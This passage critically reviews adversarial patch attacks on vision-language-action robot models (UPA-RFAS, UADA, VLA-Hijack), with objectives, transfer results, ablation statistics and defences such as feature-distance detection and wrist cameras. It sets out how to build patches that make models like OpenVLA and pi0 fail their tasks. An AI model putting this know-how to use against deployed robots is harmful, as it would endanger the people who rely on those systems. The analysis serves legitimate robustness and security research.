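| UADA | 3.8% | 81.7% | 87.3% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0.1% | 26.5% | 79.0% |

Fu and colleagues attribute UADA's poor transfer to overfitting to OpenVLA's action head, since the three architectures encode movements differently. But when they ran the earlier attacks for longer, transfer levelled off after about 100 steps instead of falling. Differences between the models could explain this plateau without overfitting.

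The two groups also disagree about why UADA patches often look like robot grippers. Lu and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign of overfitting. Fu and colleagues treat the arm as a feature that all these models need to recognise. Their attack weakens the real arm's features and makes the patch's features resemble an arm. The attack's success on UniVLA suggests that a patch can look like a robot and still transfer.

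### Changing features instead of commands

The attack by Lu and colleagues, UPA-RFAS, targets the features that leave the projector, before the action head uses them. Let $f$ be the encoder and projector together, $z_i=f(x_i)$ the features of a clean image and $\tilde z_i$ those of the same image with the patch. The attacker maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\tilde z_i-z_i\|_1+\lambda L_{\text{con}},\qquad L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\tilde z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau}},$$

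where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau=0.07$. The distance term rewards a large change in the features. The contrastive term, $L_{\text{con}}$, is meant to control the direction of that change.

The experiments use batches of only two images, which makes the contrastive term easier to interpret. For the first image it becomes

$$\log\Big(1+e^{(s(z_1,\tilde z_2)-s(z_1,\tilde z_1))/\tau}\Big).$$

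If the clean image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.5 to the other patched image, this value is about 0.003. If both similarities are equal, it is 0.69, so the attacker gains by removing whatever distinguishes one scene from another.

Two further terms act on the link between image and instruction. One draws the attention of important instruction words to the patch, and the other makes the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left" instead of the actual instruction.

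### Imitating a robust substitute

Slightly robust substitutes improve transfer between image classifiers, but adversarially training a large VLA model would take a great deal of robot data and computation. Lu and colleagues try to imitate one with a min-max step similar to RAP's:

1. With the patch fixed in one random position, the attacker takes eight gradient steps to find a faint change to the image that lowers the feature objective. No pixel changes by more than 2/255.
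2. The attacker keeps that change and updates the patch 50 times to raise the full objective, moving and rotating the patch at random each time.

The faint change is meant to force the patch to rely on features that are harder to protect. But the attacker computes the change for one position of the patch and then reuses it for many others, where it may do little to counter the patch. RAP instead recomputes its reverse perturbation before every update.

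### The linear-alignment bound

To argue that a feature change will transfer, Lu and colleagues assume that a matrix $A$ approximately converts the substitute's features into the target's:

$$f_t(x)=f_s(x)A+e(x),\qquad \|e(\tilde x)-e(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon_E .$$

The error $e$ may be large, but adding the patch must not change it by more than $\varepsilon_E$. Subtracting the clean image's features from the patched image's gives $\Delta f_t=\Delta f_s A+\Delta e$, and therefore

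$$\|\Delta f_t\|_2\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta f_s\|_2-\varepsilon_E .$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. If it is well above zero and $\varepsilon_E$ is small, a large feature change on the substitute guarantees a change on the target.

To support the assumption, they fitted a linear map between the two models' features and obtained an $R^2$ of about 0.654. The map explains about 65% of the variance in the target's features, and its typical error is about 59% of their spread, since $\sqrt{1-0.654}\approx0.59$. The models therefore have much in common, but this result does not establish either condition of the guarantee. $R^2$ is an average over images, whereas $\varepsilon_E$ has to cover every patched image the attacker considers.

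The smallest stretch is a bigger problem because it may be close to zero. Lu and colleagues also found correlations close to 1 along the best-matched feature directions, but they describe the shared part as low-dimensional, so directions outside it may hardly affect the target. Suppose $A$ multiplies changes in a shared direction by 1 and in another direction by 0.05, and $\varepsilon_E=0.2$. For a change of length 3 on the substitute, the bound is $0.05\times3-0.2=-0.05$, which doesn't guarantee that the target's features move at all. If the change lies entirely along the shared direction, they move by at least $3-0.2=2.8$.

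The distance term does not distinguish between these directions, so maximising it could overfit in feature space by producing a change that affects only the substitute. Lu and colleagues report neither $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ nor $\varepsilon_E$, so the bound motivates the attack but does not show that it must transfer.

### Transfer to relatives and to $\pi_0$

The targets are $\pi_0$ and models fine-tuned from OpenVLA with a newer recipe called OpenVLA-OFT. $\pi_0$ differs from OpenVLA in architecture, training data and action head. Lu and colleagues ran 100 trials per suite, or 400 per condition. The table compares UPA-RFAS with the most effective earlier patch in each test.

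| Target | Setting | No patch | Best earlier patch | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relative trained on all suites | Simulated | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| One relative trained on all suites | "Physical" | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| Four relatives, one per suite | Simulated | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| Four relatives, one per suite | "Physical" | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| $\pi_0$ | Simulated | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |
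| $\pi_0$ | "Physical" | 92.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

"Physical" refers to where the patch came from, not where the robot acted. In the "physical" setting, the attacker built the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings. In the simulated setting, the substitute was a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. Both settings target the same LIBERO models running in simulation, so their success rates without a patch are identical. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker "physical" results partly to the way a real robot smooths its movements, but this cannot apply to a simulated robot. They also tested a real robot on three tasks, three times, and it failed every time, but so few trials give little evidence of how often the patch would work.

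The large gains on OpenVLA's relatives are well beyond what chance would explain. On $\pi_0$, the 2.5-point lead in the simulated setting is about one standard error of the difference. The 5.5-point lead in the "physical" setting is about 2.3 standard errors, which is stronger but still modest evidence.

The transfer tests also lack a random patch as a control, and Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. They used only the feature terms of UPA-RFAS and built the patch on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model from which OpenVLA was developed. The patch reduced OpenVLA's average success from 68.75% to 41.50%, but a blank grey patch reduced it to 48.15%, so about three-quarters of the loss occurred without any optimisation. That share would probably be smaller in Lu and colleagues' tests, because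 they chose positions where the patch would not hide objects, whereas Pang, Feng and colleagues placed patches at random.

In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) independently compared UPA-RFAS with random patches on $\pi_0$ and its successor, $\pi_{0.5}$. They built the UPA-RFAS patches on an OpenVLA-OFT model and measured task success over 400 trials. On $\pi_0$, success was 89.75% without a patch, 72.50% with random patches and 63.25% with UPA-RFAS. On $\pi_{0.5}$, it was 94.00%, 86.50% and 83.50%. UPA-RFAS clearly reduced success more than random patches did on $\pi_0$, but the difference on $\pi_{0.5}$ could be due to chance. The comparison may understate the attack's effect, since the random control appears to use more than one patch and UPA-RFAS only one.

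Shared ancestry probably explains much of the difference between targets. OpenVLA succeeded on 33.2% of tasks when Pang and colleagues built their strongest patch on Prismatic-7B. It succeeded on 43.8% when they used a model with the same language model but a different vision encoder, and on 48.7% when both differed, almost the same as the 49.0% for random noise.

Results for the earlier attacks also vary between papers. For UADA patches built from BridgeData V2, Lu and colleagues report 0% success on OpenVLA's LIBERO versions, while Fu and colleagues report an average of 64%. Both use patches covering about 5% of the image, so the gap may come from differences in patch position or optimisation. An attack's lead over UADA therefore depends heavily on how well its developers ran UADA.

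### Which parts of the attack helped

Lu and colleagues removed one component at a time in the "physical" setting, with the four separately fine-tuned relatives as targets.

| Version | Average task success | Change from full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full UPA-RFAS | 61.50% | |
| Without the min-max step | 62.25% | +0.75 |
| Without the attention term | 62.50% | +1.00 |
| Without the instruction-mismatch term | 63.50% | +2.00 |
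| Without the distance term | 64.00% | +2.50 |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75% | +9.25 |
| Without either feature term | 85.75% | +24.25 |

With 400 trials, the standard error of a success rate near 61.5% is $\sqrt{0.615\times0.385/400}$, or about 2.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is about 3.4 points. The 0.75-point change is therefore no evidence that the min-max step helps, and none of the attention, mismatch and distance terms has a clear effect on its own either. Lu and colleagues nevertheless interpret every increase as support for the component they removed.

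Changing the strength of the min-max step does not make it clearly effective. At limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, task success was 62.75%, 61.50%, 58.00%, 60.50% and 61.50%. Lu and colleagues see an optimum at 4/255, but task success there is only 4.25 points (1.2 standard errors) lower than without the step, and this is the best result from five attempts.

The feature terms matter much more. Removing both raises task success by 24.25 points, about eight standard errors, and leaves an attack no better than the earlier patches. Removing only one raises task success by just 2.5 or 9.25 points, depending on the term, so each seems able to largely compensate when the other is removed.

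These standard errors cover only variation between trials. Retraining a patch from a different random start also changes its strength. When Liu and colleagues trained their own attack from four random starts, its average effect on $\pi_{0.5}$ had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Variation of that size could account for much of the 9.25 points attributed to the contrastive term, but probably not for the full 24.25.

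The ablation also does not show whether the feature terms reduce overfitting or simply make the attack stronger, because it includes no results on the substitute. The full attack does show a slight trade-off in the "physical" setting. UPA-RFAS was slightly weaker than the best UADA patch on the substitute, OpenVLA, which succeeded on 2.75% of tasks rather than 0%, but stronger on the jointly trained relative, which succeeded on 40.25% rather than 65.00%. However, both patches almost completely disable OpenVLA, which leaves little room to measure how much weaker UPA-RFAS is on the substitute.

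Patch size had a larger effect than most of the components. Enlarging the patch from 5% to 7% of the image lowered task success from 61.50% to 39.00%, a change nearly as large as the one caused by removing both feature terms.

### Does a feature change alter the action?

The linear-alignment bound applies only up to the projector. Even if the target's features must change, its language model and action head can still produce the same movement. For example, if a command depends only on a cup's position, changing features that describe the wall need not affect the command.

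Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, provide strong evidence that a patch can change a model's features without reducing its task success. They built UPA-RFAS patches for $\pi_0$ on the Spatial tasks and tested them on all four suites. A detector based on feature distances distinguished patched from clean images with a score of at least 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet $\pi_0$ succeeded on 97% of Object tasks with the patch and 95% without it. The same attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on every suite.

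The patches were built for $\pi_0$, so overfitting to a different model cannot explain this failure. Pang and colleagues propose that models such as $\pi_{0.5}$ smooth out disturbances because their action heads refine each movement over many steps. But $\pi_0$ has the same type of action head. In Wang and colleagues' tests, VLA-Hijack reduced its average success from 92% to 21%, while UPA-RFAS reduced it to 76%. The effect of a patch seems to depend on which features it changes as well as how much it changes them.

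Changing the robot's own features may be especially important to these attacks. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to UADA that preserved the features at the robot's location. As they strengthened the penalty, the attack on OpenVLA weakened until it was about as effective as random noise.

A second camera can also protect the robot's actions from an attack. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT as combining a main camera with a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own position. Liu and colleagues measured how much each view matters by attacking $\pi_{0.5}$ with a patterned tablecloth, which both cameras can see. With a plain cloth, the robot succeeded on 98% of Object tasks. Success fell to 88% when the pattern appeared only in the main camera's view, 75% when it appeared only in the wrist camera's view, and 34% when it appeared in both.

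The surface may therefore explain part of the weak transfer to $\pi_0$. When Liu and colleagues adapted the UPA-RFAS objective to the tablecloth, task success fell to 25.25% on $\pi_0$ and 64.25% on $\pi_{0.5}$, compared with 56.00% and 86.42% for random patterns of similar strength. The same general objective transferred much better when the pattern covered a larger area in both views.

Their own attack also gives clearer evidence for a simple regulariser than the UPA-RFAS ablation does for its min-max step. During training, they randomly rotated, reflected and shifted the pattern on the cloth, which lowered task success from 39.75% to 13.25% on $\pi_0$ and from 80.50% to 49.00% on $\pi_{0.5}$. Without these changes, the optimised pattern lowered success on $\pi_{0.5}$ by only about six points more than a random one. Some of the gain probably comes from the pattern still working as the robot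 moves and sees the cloth from new angles, rather than from relying less on features peculiar to the substitute.
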